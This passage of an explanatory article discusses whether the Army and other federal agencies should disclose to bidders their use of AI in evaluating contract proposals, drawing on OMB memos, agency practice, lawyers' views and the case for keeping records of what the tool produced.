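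Even a clear breach of the rules would not win a protest by itself. OMB wrote that the main memo creates no rights for the public. A company could point to a missing test as a sign that the agency was careless, but it would still have to show that the evaluation was unreasonable and that the company suffered prejudice.

Timm reads the memos as requiring civilian agencies to disclose high-impact AI in their solicitations. However, the safeguards in the main memo don't include telling bidders about it. The other memo, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), is about AI that agencies buy, so it would matter if the Army were buying evaluation software, but it offers little help to a company bidding to maintain generators.

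### Should the Army tell bidders?

The Defense Department has disclosed the use of AI in several recent solicitations, according to Defense One's *Did AI blow a $450M Army contract decision?*. In one, US Special Operations Command told bidders that it might use AI to summarise proposals, check whether they met the requirements, and highlight possible strengths, weaknesses and risks. Government staff would make all the final judgements, according to Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*.

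A losing company can use this kind of notice to decide what to ask in its debriefing, the meeting or letter in which an agency explains its decision. Alan Chvotkin, a procurement lawyer, told Federal News Network that using AI to check compliance is different from using it to evaluate proposals. A company that knows which way the agency used AI can ask who checked the result.

Without a notice, companies have to look for clues. National Law Review suggests watching for generic wording, repeated phrases and statements that don't match the proposal. These are weak clues, because evaluators copied standard phrases and misread proposals long before language models existed. A company that relies on them may wrongly accuse an agency, and the resulting protest takes up everyone's time.

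Another argument concerns fairness. In June 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for many federal agencies, proposed a clause that would make contractors disclose the AI they use in their work. Timm points out that the proposal would not make the agency disclose its own use of AI. Bidders can benefit from advertising their AI. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration paid a 15% premium to a company that planned to use Google's Gemini to keep documents up to date, although the evaluation criteria did not mention AI. GAO accepted that the plan was relevant to those criteria.

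The arguments against disclosure are mostly practical. Chvotkin doubts that it would change proposals much and expects agencies to reveal "a little bit, but not a lot". An agency could truthfully state that it "may" use AI whether it uses AI on every bid or on none. A notice could also give every losing company another reason to protest. In *Evaluating contract bids with AI?*, Smalley expects that a win for TRAX could call other awards into question and prompt a rush of requests for government records.

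Detailed disclosure could let companies tailor their proposals to the software. National Law Review already advises them to use clear structure and precise terms in case an AI tool summarises their proposals, and this should help human readers too. But a company that knew the tool's exact instructions could fill its proposal with the phrases most likely to earn a strength.

The Army could avoid much of this by saying in the solicitation what the tool does and who checks it, while keeping the instructions confidential. If a company protested, its lawyers could see the instructions under a protective order, which GAO already uses for rivals' prices and proposals. The notice would take a few sentences. It would probably prompt some protests, but companies are already making these allegations without a notice.

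A notice is much less useful if the agency keeps no record. According to Burr & Forman, Special Operations Command described its tool as "output-only" and said it would not save the generated reports. A losing company then cannot compare what the tool wrote with what the evaluators signed. Smalley wants a lasting record of what each system did. He works for Seekr, which sells AI to the defence sector, and Burr & Forman represents companies in protests, so both have a commercial interest in the issue. But records would also protect the Army. If the White Sands board had saved its drafts and they showed that a person wrote the "mirroring" weakness, the Army could have used them to answer TRAX's main allegation.
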